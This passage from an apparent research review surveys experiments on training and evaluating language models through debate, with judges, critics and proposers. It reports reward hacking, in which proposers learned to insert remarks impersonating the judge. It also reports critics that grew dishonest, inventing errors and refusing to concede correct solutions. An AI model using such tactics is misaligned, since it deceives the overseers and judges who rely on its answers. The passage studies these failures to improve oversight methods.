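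Srivastava and colleagues provide a cleaner measure with models they trained on GSM8K's separate training questions and tested on GSM-Plus. The models' average accuracy rose from 57.6% to 62.7%, about the same as the 62.1% that the untrained models reached with a vote over three answers. On GSM8K itself, a vote over the untrained model's answers was more accurate than the trained model's single answer for five of the six models.

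### Would ordinary training do as well?

Training on debates takes more computation than ordinary training, so a fair comparison has to give both the same amount. In the main experiments of Liu and colleagues, both methods ran for 200 steps, but the debate method also generated second answers and updated the model more often. They therefore ran a shorter version of the debate method, with 125 steps, on the 4B model. Based on the published settings, this version generated about 384,000 answers and ordinary training about 410,000, not counting those for problems that both methods sampled and then discarded.

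| Training of Qwen3-4B | Vote over 5 | Debate, 10 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 200 steps | 52.8% | 52.9% |
| With debate practice, 125 steps | 51.8% | 55.8% |
| With debate practice, 200 steps | 54.2% | 57.7% |

With the shorter training, the model still did 2.9 points better in debates, but the vote over its first answers was a point worse than after ordinary training. Liu and colleagues did not score single answers in this comparison, so that vote is the nearest substitute, and it provides no evidence that debate practice improves independent answers more than the same amount of ordinary training. The gain in debates is easier to attribute to the practice, because after the full training the share of answers that changed from wrong to right in an exchange rose from 5.3% to 9.4%, and the share that changed from right to wrong fell from 3.3% to 2.2%.

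Samanta and colleagues tested whether the majority answer in a debate could replace an answer key well enough to label training data. When they trained Llama-8B with GRPO, labels from the answer key led to debate scores of 48.6% on MATH and 83.2% on GSM8K, compared with 44.8% and 84.2% for labels from the majority. The majority labels did nearly as well, which is useful where no answer key exists. Only the source of the labels differed, so the comparison doesn't show what training without debate would have achieved.

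They came closer to answering that question by training on a vote over the agents' first answers. The table shows how many points each kind of training added to single-answer accuracy, averaged over three seeds.

| Model and benchmark | First-answer vote, GRPO | First-answer vote, DPO | Debate majority, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2B, MATH | +18.0 | +2.3 | +16.7 |
| Llama-3B, MATH | +5.3 | +3.4 | +12.5 |
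| Phi-4B, MATH | +6.1 | +0.1 | +6.9 |
| Llama-8B, MATH | +7.5 | +3.7 | +17.1 |
| Qwen-2B, GSM8K | +24.5 | +15.9 | +23.8 |
| Llama-3B, GSM8K | −22.3 | +1.6 | +3.7 |
| Phi-4B, GSM8K | +4.8 | +5.9 | +7.3 |
| Llama-8B, GSM8K | −13.5 | +12.9 | +18.2 |

With DPO, models trained on the debate majority outperformed those trained on the vote in all eight comparisons, which is the best evidence here that debates can improve single answers. However, each debate generated six answers while the vote used three, and the debate version also included the peers' solutions in the training prompts. The vote might also have provided better labels with twice as many answers. The training method mattered as much as the labels. With GRPO, training on the vote gave slightly better results than training on debate for Qwen-2B, but it severely lowered both Llama models' scores on GSM8K.

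A narrower test measured the effect of including peers' solutions in the training prompts. On GSM8K, including them improved first answers by 0.9 to 1.9 points and the vote after a debate by 1.4 to 3.2 points. As in the experiments of Liu and colleagues, training with other agents' solutions helped more when the model could also read such solutions at test time.

Srivastava and colleagues compared their method with the untrained models and with debate, so their results cannot separate the value of debate from that of further training. When they trained three models only on questions that the agents had debated, accuracy on GSM-Plus was 2.2 to 6.8 points lower than when they also included questions on which the agents had agreed at once. The smaller training set may explain some of this loss, but much of the useful material evidently came from questions that needed no debate, and a simple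 vote would have given those questions the same labels.

They and Samanta and colleagues also got different results on which training method works best. GRPO raised Qwen2.5-3B's score on GSM-Plus from 61.8% to 69.5%, and DPO raised it to 64.3%, while imitating the debate's solutions lowered it to 58.3%. Samanta and colleagues usually got better results from DPO than from GRPO. The two groups built their rewards and prompts differently, so neither method is clearly better for training on debates.

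### Training that makes a model worse

Settings that helped one model could sharply lower another's score. After 10,000 training steps on GSM8K at a temperature of 0.2, Qwen2.5-14B scored 93.7%, but Llama-3.1-8B fell from 81.7% to 0.2% and Llama-3.2-3B from 72.6% to 3.3%. Both Llama models had improved with shorter training at the same temperature. Qwen2.5-7B scored below its original 90.7% with all six combinations of settings.

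In the results Srivastava and colleagues report for four models, a second cycle of debate and training did not raise any model's best score on GSM8K or GSM-Plus above its best from the first cycle. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, fell from 55.9% to at most 50.1% on GSM-Plus, still well above its original 42.0%. Llama-3.2-3B fell to 23.0% with one group of settings but kept 52.4% with another.

Srivastava and colleagues link these losses to how far training moves a model from its previous version. They measured this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models give every output the same probability and grows as their probabilities differ more. For the 1.5B model, the divergence was 0.37 at a sampling temperature of 1.0 and 0.19 at a temperature of 0.4, and the lower temperature preserved much more of the accuracy. They therefore lowered the temperature in later cycles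 for models of up to 3 billion parameters.

Repeated training also lowered scores in later debates. With the standard debate settings, the 7B model scored 77.0% on GSM-Plus after one cycle of training and 69.9% after two. The 3B model's score fell from 70.3% to 63.4%. The training rewarded only answers that a model gave alone, so the models had no practice that would preserve their ability to read their peers' answers.

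Even after such practice, agents can spread mistakes when they exchange solutions. Liu and colleagues' 4B model scored 87.0% by vote and 85.9% after an exchange on the easiest of their four benchmarks. In one example, the agents had to simplify (−k + 4) + (−2 + 3k) to 2k + 2. One agent invented a further question about the coefficient of k and answered 2, and more agents gave a wrong answer after reading its long solution. Before the exchange, wrong solutions averaged about 7,100 tokens and right ones about 2,200, so Liu and colleagues suspect that the wrong ones dominated what the agents read.

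### Paying for the debate once

A debate at test time costs extra for every question. If training could give single answers the same quality, the developer would pay for debates only during training, and each later answer would cost one call. Suppose training on debates takes E extra answers and the trained model replaces a debate that uses d answers per question. Counting answers alone, the training pays for itself after

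E / (d − 1)

questions. In the full 200-step training of the 4B model, debate practice required about 205,000 more answers than ordinary training. If one answer could then replace a ten-answer debate, the developer would recover the extra answers after about 23,000 questions. The real figure depends on the cost of updating the model and on the length of the prompts, but a popular service could pass it quickly.

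The calculation holds only if the trained model's single answer is as good as the debate it replaces. After Samanta and colleagues' DPO training, a single answer beat the untrained model's debate in only five of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, three of them with Llama-8B. In the other seven, a developer would make fewer calls but lose accuracy.

Ordinary training also produces a model that needs only one call per answer, so that isn't by itself a reason to train on debates. Where an answer key exists, training on debates is better only if it improves single answers more than the same effort spent on ordinary training would, and the 125-step experiment gives little reason to expect that. The case for debate is stronger where there is no key, because the agents' majority answer can then be used as the label. However, a majority vote over independent answers can also provide labels,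 and it doesn't need the extra round.

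## Does learning to win debates make the opening answer more accurate?

Learning to win debates made the opening answer more accurate in the main experiments on competition mathematics, but the gain over simpler training was small. In the largest experiment, a model that learned to win debates gave opening answers about two percentage points more accurate than a model that learned to satisfy the same judge without an opponent. The judge does not always stay reliable during this training, and the evidence conflicts on whether the critic has to learn too.

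The methods in the previous section rewarded answers for matching an answer key or a majority. In debate training, the reward is a judge's verdict, and usually one model learns to play both proposer and critic. Developers could therefore use the method on tasks without an answer key. Researchers use tasks with known answers only to check the effects of training.

Proposer accuracy is the natural measure of success, because the finished model will normally answer users with no critic or judge present. Judge accuracy matters mostly as a means of improving the proposer, but on a task without an answer key, the judge's verdicts may also be the developer's only sign of how training is going.

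### Training with and without a critic

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school pupils. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdict supplies the reward.) Each debate ran as follows:

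1. The proposer reasons in private and writes a solution.
2. The critic, which is the same model with a different prompt, replies within a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words.
3. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model that stays fixed throughout, judges eight times whether the final answer is right.
4. The proposer's reward is the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic gets the rest. If six of the eight accept the solution, the proposer earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

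The judge solved 66.7% of the test problems on its own. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The table compares debate with two other ways of rewarding the same model.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on test problems | With further training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge who sees only the solution | 72.6% | Accuracy fell |
| Judge who also sees a critique | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed near its peak |
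| Comparison with the true answer | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between the judge's unaided verdicts and the true answers. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that debate's peak is really higher, but they admit this figure is too high because the calculation treats several solutions to the same problem as independent.

The researchers care more about what happened after accuracy peaked. Without a critic, the proposer's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, a pattern called reward hacking. The proposer had learned to insert remarks impersonating the judge or a critic, and these appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic present, the proposer did not learn to impersonate the judge or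 a critic, although it still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed. A developer with no answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that stays near its peak is more useful than the two-point difference suggests.

To track the judge, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient,

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)),

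where TP and FN are the numbers of right solutions that the judge accepts and rejects, and TN and FP are the numbers of wrong solutions that it rejects and accepts. The coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. In the earlier example of 100 questions, where the proposer improved from 60 to 70 right solutions and the judge got worse, it falls from 0.58 to 0.29. In the real experiment it declined steadily without a critic and held up for much longer with one.

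Part of that difference may come from slower training. The debate runs used a quarter of the judge-only runs' learning rate (the size of each update to the model), and only about half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. A proposer that changes more slowly will take longer to learn to fool the judge. Slower training less easily explains the higher peak, though a smaller learning rate can itself lead to a better model. A judge-only run with equally small updates would separate the effect of slower training from the effect of debate.

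### Why the proposer can improve while the judge gets worse

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with those of Wells and colleagues (2026), who ran a similar experiment with a very different outcome for the judge. Wells and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, on the harder problems in MATH. The judge ruled after one critique in the shorter of their two formats, while in the longer one the proposer answered the critique and the critic then spoke again. They also trained two proposers for comparison, one on the judge's verdict alone, which they expected to do worst, and one on the true answers, which they expected to do best.

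With Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, proposer accuracy under debate was between that of the other two methods, as the researchers had expected. With a second copy of the Qwen model as the judge, the methods were hard to tell apart because that judge had graded nearly every solution correctly from the start, so a critic could add little.

The weak judge's accuracy still dropped sharply after the first 50 training steps in the longer format, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to harshly criticize every solution, whether or not it had found a mistake. It often agreed with the proposer in its first speech, then attacked the solution in its last, when the proposer could no longer reply. The proposer's accuracy kept rising despite the judge's decline.

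This is less paradoxical than it sounds. A judge can reject most right solutions and still reward them more often than wrong ones, and as Arcadia Alignment points out, training only needs a signal that is informative on average. Suppose the judge accepts right solutions with probability a and wrong ones with probability b, and a share p of the model's solutions are right. The average reward is pa + (1 − p)b. A right solution therefore earns

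(1 − p)(a − b)

more than the average, and a wrong one earns p(a − b) less. Training that compares a model's solutions with one another will favour the right ones whenever a is greater than b. The difference a − b is Youden's J, the measure described earlier for judges.

For example, suppose 70% of solutions are right. A judge that accepts 90% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones is 81% accurate. If a harsh critic lowers those acceptance rates to 20% and 2%, the judge's accuracy falls to 43%. But a right solution is now ten times as likely to earn a reward as a wrong one, so the proposer still has a reason to solve the problem correctly.

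The argument fails when something else affects the verdict more than correctness does. If a right answer raises the chance of acceptance by 18 percentage points and a sentence impersonating the judge raises it by 50, the model will learn the impersonation faster. Proposers trained without a critic seem to have done this. A critic that makes every solution look worse lowers the judge's accuracy but doesn't give the proposer a new trick to learn, which may be why harsh criticism harmed the opening answers so little.

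Kenton and colleagues found the same split when they tried to create a bad critic. They weakened their judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, then told the critic to lead it to the wrong verdict. The critic invented arithmetic errors throughout training and made the judge less reliable, but the proposer's peak accuracy was roughly the same as with an ordinary critic. In a related test, they told the proposer to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and the proposer ended up about as accurate as one that never received it. They call this a mild test because a prompt is easier to override than a tendency to deceive learned in training.

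Wells and colleagues' results are preliminary. They come from one random seed, and the researchers put more work into the debate prompts than into the prompts for the judge-only control. They also capped each piece of text at 768 tokens. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the cap was meant to handicap a model that could already solve most of the problems. If so, some of the improvement may have come from learning to finish within the limit, as with the short answers in Samanta and colleagues' experiments. The cap applied to every method, so it does not explain why debate beat the judge-only control.

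### Keeping the critic in check

In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic in Kenton and colleagues' experiment also came to win on almost every problem, because its critiques grew much longer and the judge was biased towards long speeches. Kenton and colleagues think that a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain it. Their limit of 150 words is far tighter than the 768 tokens in the other experiment, which may explain much of the difference between the two judges. The critic spoke last in both experiments, so speaking last cannot be the whole problem.

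Even with the limit, training made the critic less honest. One version of its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions and criticise only errors that mattered. It often conceded early in training but rarely did later, and it learned to quibble over ambiguous wording in the problems, such as whether a number had to be real. Critics with an openly adversarial prompt ended up behaving the same way. In the experiments of Elasky and colleagues, described earlier, the critic had nothing to gain and could agree with the proposer. Here, rewarding the critic for winning made it less willing to agree, even when it was told to confirm correct solutions.

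A word limit also stops an honest critic from explaining a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues looked for other obstacles by using the answer key to train a critic against a fixed proposer. The critic learned reasonably well when they rewarded it for classifying solutions correctly, but improved only slowly when they rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. It could evidently recognise many mistakes that it could not get the judge to accept, either because the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from or because the judge rarely changed its verdict.

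Letting the proposer rebut the critique made no difference with the full-strength judge but helped with the handicapped one. With that judge, both judge reliability and proposer accuracy were highest with a rebuttal, lower with only a critique, and lowest with neither. The rebuttal raised proposer accuracy almost to the level reached with the full-strength judge and a critique alone. The speeches were poor, with critics making up quotations and proposers answering in bold capitals, but the judge still focused more on the mathematics than it did without the rebuttal. The earlier caution about slow training also applies here, because with three speeches to train, only a third of the batch goes to the opening solution.

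### Imitating training by selection

Training runs are expensive, and when both roles share a model, it is difficult to change one role's strength without affecting the other. Arcadia Alignment instead imitated training with best-of-N, which selects among outputs a model has already written. These outputs came from the large tree of solutions, critiques and rebuttals described earlier.

Suppose a judge scores N solutions and ranks them from 1, the worst, to N, the best. If we draw n of them at random, putting each back before the next draw, and keep the highest-ranked, the chance of ending up with the solution at rank k is

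(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ.

With 50 solutions, the top-ranked one has a 2% chance of being selected when n = 1, 18% when n = 10 and 33% when n = 20. Raising n shifts probability towards solutions the judge scores highly, much as training does, but leaves the model unchanged. Reversing the ranking in the same formula selects the critiques that lower a solution's score most. To combine the two, the researchers averaged each solution's scores under the selected critiques, used those averages to select among solutions, and checked how often the selected solution was correct.

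They applied this to 28 questions from LiveCodeBench (competitive programming), ARC-AGI-1 (an earlier set of the coloured-grid puzzles) and miniF2F (mathematical theorems to prove in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs). The debater, Claude Sonnet 4.6, got each question right in no more than 60% of its attempts.

Selecting solutions by the judge's verdict alone raised accuracy on ARC-AGI-1 by about 20 points. On LiveCodeBench, it made solutions more convincing but less accurate, which is reward hacking without any training. Showing the judge a critique stopped the decline in accuracy and also helped on the Lean proofs. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1 but lowered it on the proofs.

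Because a debate contains more text than a single solution, the researchers also gave the proposer as many extra thinking tokens as the longest debate had used. Debate still did better on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1, but the extra thinking helped more on the Lean proofs. This is one of the few comparisons in which debate beats single-turn answering when both can generate a similar amount of text. However, the judge selected among many solutions in both cases, and 28 questions are too few to establish the size of the advantage.

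### Does the critic have to learn?

Proposer accuracy was almost the same whether the critique was the most damaging of ten or came from an ordinary critic prompted to attack the solution. A follow-up analysis posted under Arcadia Alignment's study suggests that having several critiques matters more than having the harshest one.

Averaging can do this without any improvement in the critic. Suppose a right solution scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 after three different critiques, and a wrong one scores 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2. With one random critique for each, the wrong solution scores higher in two of the nine possible pairings. The right solution ranks first by average score (0.7 to 0.5) and by lowest score (0.4 to 0.2). Once the judge's scores are averaged, a more hostile critic has little left to correct. The exception in the follow-up was LiveCodeBench with rebuttals, where harsher selection seemed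 to help, but in the original study that gain was indistinguishable from noise.

Critic selection helped on about half of the ten programming problems, usually where a stronger critic could work out a numerical counterexample. In one problem, a walker starts at the centre of a tree with N branches of M points each and moves to a random neighbouring point at every step. The task is to find the average number of steps to visit every point. The proposer had guessed the formula NM(NM + N − 1) from a single worked case. In a weak critique, the critic tried several small cases and wrongly concluded that the formula fitted them all, which left the judge 59% confident in the solution. In a stronger critique, the critic claimed that the answer for two branches of one point each is 4, not the 6 given by the formula, and the judge's confidence fell to zero.

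The correct answer for that case is 5, because the walker needs one step to reach the first point, one to return, and then three more on average to reach the other. The formula was wrong, so the critique led the judge to the right verdict even though its own calculation was also wrong. A judge that answers in one word cannot check the number, and an equally confident and specific critique might have led it to reject a correct formula.

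The finding that an ordinary critic is enough conflicts with what Kenton and colleagues saw in training. In their preliminary experiments, using critics that did not learn gave results no better than the judge alone. They concluded that the critic has to train alongside the proposer.

This may be because best-of-N only chooses among things the model already writes, separately for each question, while training can take a rare trick that works on one question and spread it to all of them, as happened with the impersonations. In a further sign of this, when Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of their problems, the ability to please the judge carried over to new problems better than mathematical skill did, perhaps because a judge has the same weaknesses whatever the question. A fixed critic may cope with Sonnet's ordinary mistakes but still fail against a proposer that has learned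 over thousands of attempts to get past it. Neither result is firm, however, since one group ran no training and the other has published few details of its fixed critics.

### Training debaters who cannot choose their answer

An earlier paper, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), tested whether training makes debates more useful to the judge. It used the hidden-passage questions from QuALITY and assigned each debater a side, so it could not measure proposer accuracy. The debaters were copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and the judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that the researchers had trained on human verdicts.

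The training method adapts Direct Preference Optimization to use the judge's confidence. If two speeches for the same side leave the judge with confidence C₀ and C₁ in that side, the model learns to prefer the first with probability σ(7(C₀ − C₁)). For confidences of 0.8 and 0.6, that probability is about 80%, whereas the standard method would simply treat the first speech as the winner.

After training, the model beat its starting version in 82.5% of debates, and the judge was four points more accurate when two trained copies debated each other. A consultant trained to persuade the same judge became more persuasive, but the judge became no more accurate. The trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the passage than before, while the consultants quoted 70% fewer. The correlation between success with the trained judge and success with GPT-4o was 0.98 for debaters and 0.51 for consultants.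 The consultants had apparently learned what worked on one judge.

Judges were as accurate after one turn, when neither debater had seen the other's argument, as after a second turn in which the debaters could reply to each other. A one-turn debate has the same format as two consultants arguing separately for opposite answers, so any difference in accuracy must come from training. At every point measured in the second half of training, judges were more accurate with debaters than with consultants. Arnesen and colleagues' results therefore suggest that training against an opponent helps even when the judge gains nothing from a second turn.

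The critics in the mathematics experiments turned out worse partly because no program marked their claims about a proof as true or false. Debaters, by contrast, could win by supplying verified quotations, which the judge could trust.

### Protocols that are harder to train

Some designs try to stop dishonest debaters from exploiting the judge by changing the rules of the game. One problem they address is the obfuscated argument, in which a dishonest debater splits a claim into so many difficult parts that an honest opponent cannot find the flaw. Prover–estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, handles it like this:

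1. A prover divides a claim into smaller claims.
2. An estimator gives each of them a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks the one where it thinks the estimator is most mistaken, and the process repeats on that claim.
4. When a claim is simple enough, a trusted checker decides whether it is true.

In theory, a prover with a false claim gains nothing by hiding the flaw if the estimator's probabilities are accurate. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train such a prover and estimator on QuALITY, using Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the prover with GRPO and penalised the estimator by (y − p)², where p is the estimator's probability that the claim is true, and y is 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false.

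Neither role learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and in a sample debate its probabilities were close to 0.5 even though it could read the passage. The prover changed little from its starting model, its average reward stayed near or below zero, and its smaller claims drifted away from the original question. Guan and Hou conclude that a model cannot learn from the theory's incentives through ordinary training, and they argue that scale alone does not explain the failure.

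The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. The prover was updated only once every five iterations, so a run of 100 iterations gave it about 20 updates, and its training signal depended on claims that were often incoherent. The experiment shows that small models could not play this game well enough to learn from it. A capable model that learned the game and still became dishonest would be much stronger evidence against the theory, but no prover in this experiment learned the game.

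In the prover–verifier game, a related design, accuracy fell even though the opponents did learn. The game trains a helpful prover to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, a sneaky prover to write wrong ones that the verifier accepts, and the verifier itself. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) reproduced the original version by Kirchner and colleagues and confirmed their finding that the helpful prover's accuracy began to fall after some time. Accuracy did not fall when a separate model solved the problems and the prover only had to make the solutions easier to check. Training a model to get its solutions accepted can therefore reduce accuracy when the same model must also find the answer, even if the verifier is learning too.

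## Can a debate test reasoning that a single answer hides?

A debate can show whether a model can defend a correct answer and how it reacts to opposition, which a single answer cannot. Researchers have therefore used debates to rank models as well as to improve their answers. The rankings broadly agree with ordinary test scores, and memorising a benchmark's answers seems to do little to help a model win debates. But the published experiments don't show that the winners reason better, because a model can also win by being more persuasive.

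### Turning a test question into a debate

Cao and Zhao (2025), in *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need*, built a debate benchmark from 50 randomly chosen questions from MMLU-Pro. Each debate works as follows:

1. A program removes the wrong options, leaving only the question and the official answer.
2. One model, the defender, receives the official answer and argues for it.
3. The other, the challenger, also sees that answer, but its prompt claims that the system has rejected it. The challenger has to propose a different answer and argue for that.
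4. After at least two rounds, in which both sides speak, a judge without the answer key picks a winner or asks for another round.
5. If there is still no winner after five rounds, the defender wins.

For the earlier sum, the defender would argue for 13 and the challenger might choose 25. Under its prompt, the judge must decide only which side argued more convincingly, without working out the right answer. In the judged debates described earlier, by contrast, the judge had to decide which answer was true.

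Eleven models debated one another in both roles on all 50 questions, and GPT-4o judged the debates. Each model took part in 1,000 of the 5,500 debates, and its score is the number it won. The debates lasted a little over 11,000 rounds in total, so most must have ended after the minimum of two.

To add new models without rerunning the whole tournament, Cao and Zhao use TrueSkill, a rating system that keeps an estimate μ of each player's skill and a measure σ of its uncertainty. Player i beats player j with probability

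Φ((μᵢ − μⱼ) / √(2β² + σᵢ² + σⱼ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and β, set here to 4.5, represents luck in a single contest. Once the uncertainties are small, a lead of 6.4 points means an 84% chance of winning.

They preferred TrueSkill to the older Bradley–Terry method because adding one model raised DeepSeek V3's Bradley–Terry score from 1963 to 1981. That is a weak reason, since the scores of the other ten models also rose, by 23 to 28 points. Bradley–Terry predictions depend only on the gaps between scores, and those hardly changed.

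### How well the two rankings agree

| Model | Single-turn accuracy | Debates won out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80% | 718 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 74% | 759 |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 581 |
| Mistral Large | 70% | 636 |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 564 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 60% | 621 |
| Mixtral 8×22B | 56% | 385 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 348 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 48% | 263 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 38% | 395 |
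| Mistral 7B | 34% | 230 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how far two rankings agree. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, it equals

1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

The rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. For these two lists it is 0.89, mostly because the same six models lead both. It is only 0.66 among those six and 0.40 among the other five.

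Cao and Zhao attribute Claude 3.5 Haiku's rise of two places to better argumentation. The rise may be luck, because a single-turn score from 50 questions has a standard error of six or seven points, which is too large to rank neighbouring models reliably.

A longer single-turn test would rank the models with less computation. Cao and Zhao suggest placing a new model by having it debate a model from the middle of the list, then one from the upper or lower half, and so on. With eleven reference models, this takes up to four opponents and 400 debates, or at least 2,000 model calls including the verdicts. A single-turn test could use the same number of calls to cover 2,000 different MMLU-Pro questions, which would reduce the standard error to about one point. Debate is therefore worth the extra computation only if it measures something that more questions would not.

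The debates ranked the models consistently. With one marginal exception, if one model beat a second and the second beat a third, the first also beat the third. Cao and Zhao take this as evidence that debates measure real differences in reasoning, but any stable trait could produce the same pattern. If the judge favoured long speeches and some models always wrote more than others, the ranking would be just as consistent.

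They also ran a tournament of five open models on 448 GPQA questions and again found a consistent ranking. However, the judge, Llama 4 Scout, was also one of the debaters, and it won 78% to 87% of its debates against each opponent. It may well have been the best debater, but a preference for its own style would have had the same effect. They give no single-turn scores for this test, so it cannot show whether debate and single-turn rankings agree on harder questions.

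*Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models via Debates* (2024) ran an earlier debate tournament, and its rankings generally agreed with those of Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the reply they prefer from two anonymous models. Since the Arena rankings are based on preference, the agreement also doesn't show whether the debates measured reasoning or persuasion.

### A model that had seen the answers

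Models learn from huge collections of text, which may include the questions and answers of public benchmarks. Researchers call this contamination. A contaminated model can score well by recalling answers, and a single-turn test may not reveal this.

Cao and Zhao trained Llama 3.1 8B on their 50 test questions to find out whether debates would reveal this training. The model's single-turn accuracy rose from 50% to 82%, slightly above Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. The table shows how often the original and trained versions won their debates.

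| Debater | Opponent | All debates | As defender | As challenger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Llama | Original Llama | 46% | 48% | 44% |
| Original Llama | DeepSeek V3 | 17% | 22% | 12% |
| Trained Llama | DeepSeek V3 | 16% | 26% | 6% |

The trained model did slightly worse overall, but with only 100 debates per pairing, the difference is too small to show that training harmed it. Its 46% result against the original model has a standard error of five percentage points. Its drop from 17% to 16% against DeepSeek is a difference of one debate, and its drop as challenger is a difference of three debates.

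The trained Llama improved much less in debates than we would expect from its new single-turn score. Sonnet, with almost the same single-turn accuracy, won 72% of its debates, while the trained Llama could not clearly beat its original version. A model that does much better on the test than in debates may therefore have memorised answers.

However, part of this result follows from the rules. Both debaters see the official answer, and the challenger has to argue against it, so neither benefits from having memorised the answer or worked it out beforehand. The benchmark therefore tests how well a model can argue about the answer, and training on the test questions may have damaged that ability.

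Earlier work makes such damage plausible. In *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024) trained three models on medical and common-sense questions with answers but no reasoning steps, and on GSM8K with the steps included. Training often made the models less accurate when they wrote out their reasoning, especially the smallest, an 8-billion-parameter Llama. That model's written reasoning was also often poor after training.

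A model may also stop writing out its reasoning without losing the ability to reason. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, trained four small reasoning models on chemistry answers that came with explanations but without the separate reasoning these models normally write first. The models quickly began to skip that reasoning, but in several cases accuracy stayed high on replies that still included it. A debater that had learned to reply with a bare answer would lose for a similar reason, though the comparison is loose because Llama 3.1 8B does not write this kind of separate reasoning.

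Having the model debate questions outside the training set could distinguish damage from memorisation. It should debate them worse than before if training damaged its ability to argue, and as well as before if it only memorised answers. Cao and Zhao did not run this test or train a comparison model on different questions in the same format.

Other studies of contamination have used comparison models, but tested them with follow-up or altered questions instead of debates. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *KIEval*, had GPT-4 question a model about the subject of a benchmark question for up to five rounds, then scored the model's replies. They trained three copies of Llama 2 7B on ordinary conversations. Two were also trained on the ARC-Challenge test questions, one during this stage and the other in an earlier one.

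| Training | Single-turn accuracy | Conversation score |
|---|---|---|
| No test questions | 52.8% | 66.3 |
| Test questions among the conversations | 69.8% | 56.1 |
| Test questions in the earlier stage | 76.8% | 51.2 |

All three copies had the conversational training, so that training alone cannot explain why the contaminated copies scored lower in conversation. But the comparison does not separate the effect of memorising answers from the effect of training on short test answers.

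*LLM-as-an-Interviewer* (2024) comes closer to separating them by also training models on similar questions that are not in the test. On MATH, the small open model OLMoE scored 10% after training on the benchmark's training problems and 84% after training on the test problems. When another model altered the test problems, the scores fell to 5% and 8% respectively, so nearly all of the gain from memorisation disappeared. In a similar experiment, *JudgeAgent* (2025) trained three models on test questions and found that they did about as well as their original versions on newly generated questions. Altered questions can therefore expose memorised answers without a debate.

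A debate might still detect when a model has memorised answers without understanding the reasons for them. To test this, researchers could train one copy of a model on bare answers and another on worked solutions to the same questions, then have both debate. *MathShikkha* (2026) made a similar comparison for maths problems in Bangla, but without debates. The model trained on bare answers produced no reasoning to inspect.

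### What a win measures

In the tournament, who was debating mattered more than which side had the correct answer. When Mistral 7B defended official answers against DeepSeek V3, it won only 10% of the debates. Cao and Zhao present this as evidence that the benchmark can identify a stronger model, but it also means that the judge preferred DeepSeek's case against the official answer 90% of the time. In debates between DeepSeek and the original Llama, the official answer won 88% of the time when DeepSeek defended it but only 22% when Llama did.

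Cao and Zhao acknowledge that debates might reward persuasiveness over correctness, but argue that rhetoric without substance stops working on difficult questions. DeepSeek's wins as challenger are hard to reconcile with this, because although some official answers may be wrong, surely most are not. A challenger that realised the official answer was right and said so would presumably lose, so the benchmark penalises honest concessions.

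Win rates also depend on the opponents and the judge. The table lists ways to separate these influences and shows whether Cao and Zhao used each one.

| What else could decide a win | Control | Used? |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker opponents | Every model debates every other | Yes |
| An easier side | Each model argues both sides | Yes |
| One judge's taste | Different judges | Only for four debaters, with no human judges |
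| The judge's existing opinion | Record the judge's answer before the debate | No |
| Length or style | Equalise length, or rewrite speeches in one style | No |
| Persuasive false claims | Check the arguments independently | No |

Arguing both sides also balances any advantage from speaking first or last. Judges might still reward debaters that have learned the judges' tastes, as with the trained debaters described earlier, and controlling for roles would not remove that advantage.

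To test whether the choice of judge mattered, seven models each judged a tournament among the same four debaters. Six of them ranked the debaters in the same order. The seventh, Mistral 7B, could not follow the required format for verdicts, so the software kept giving the win to the defender and every debater finished with about 150 wins. Judges also showed little sign of favouring themselves. Mistral Large awarded itself 209 wins out of 300, fewer than the 215 it received from GPT-4o.

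However, agreement among language models may only mean that they share preferences. In *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024), GPT-4 matched human verdicts in 86% of 75 debates, but changing the labels for the two sides could make models noticeably worse judges. GPT-3.5 did worse than chance when prompted to name the loser instead of the winner.

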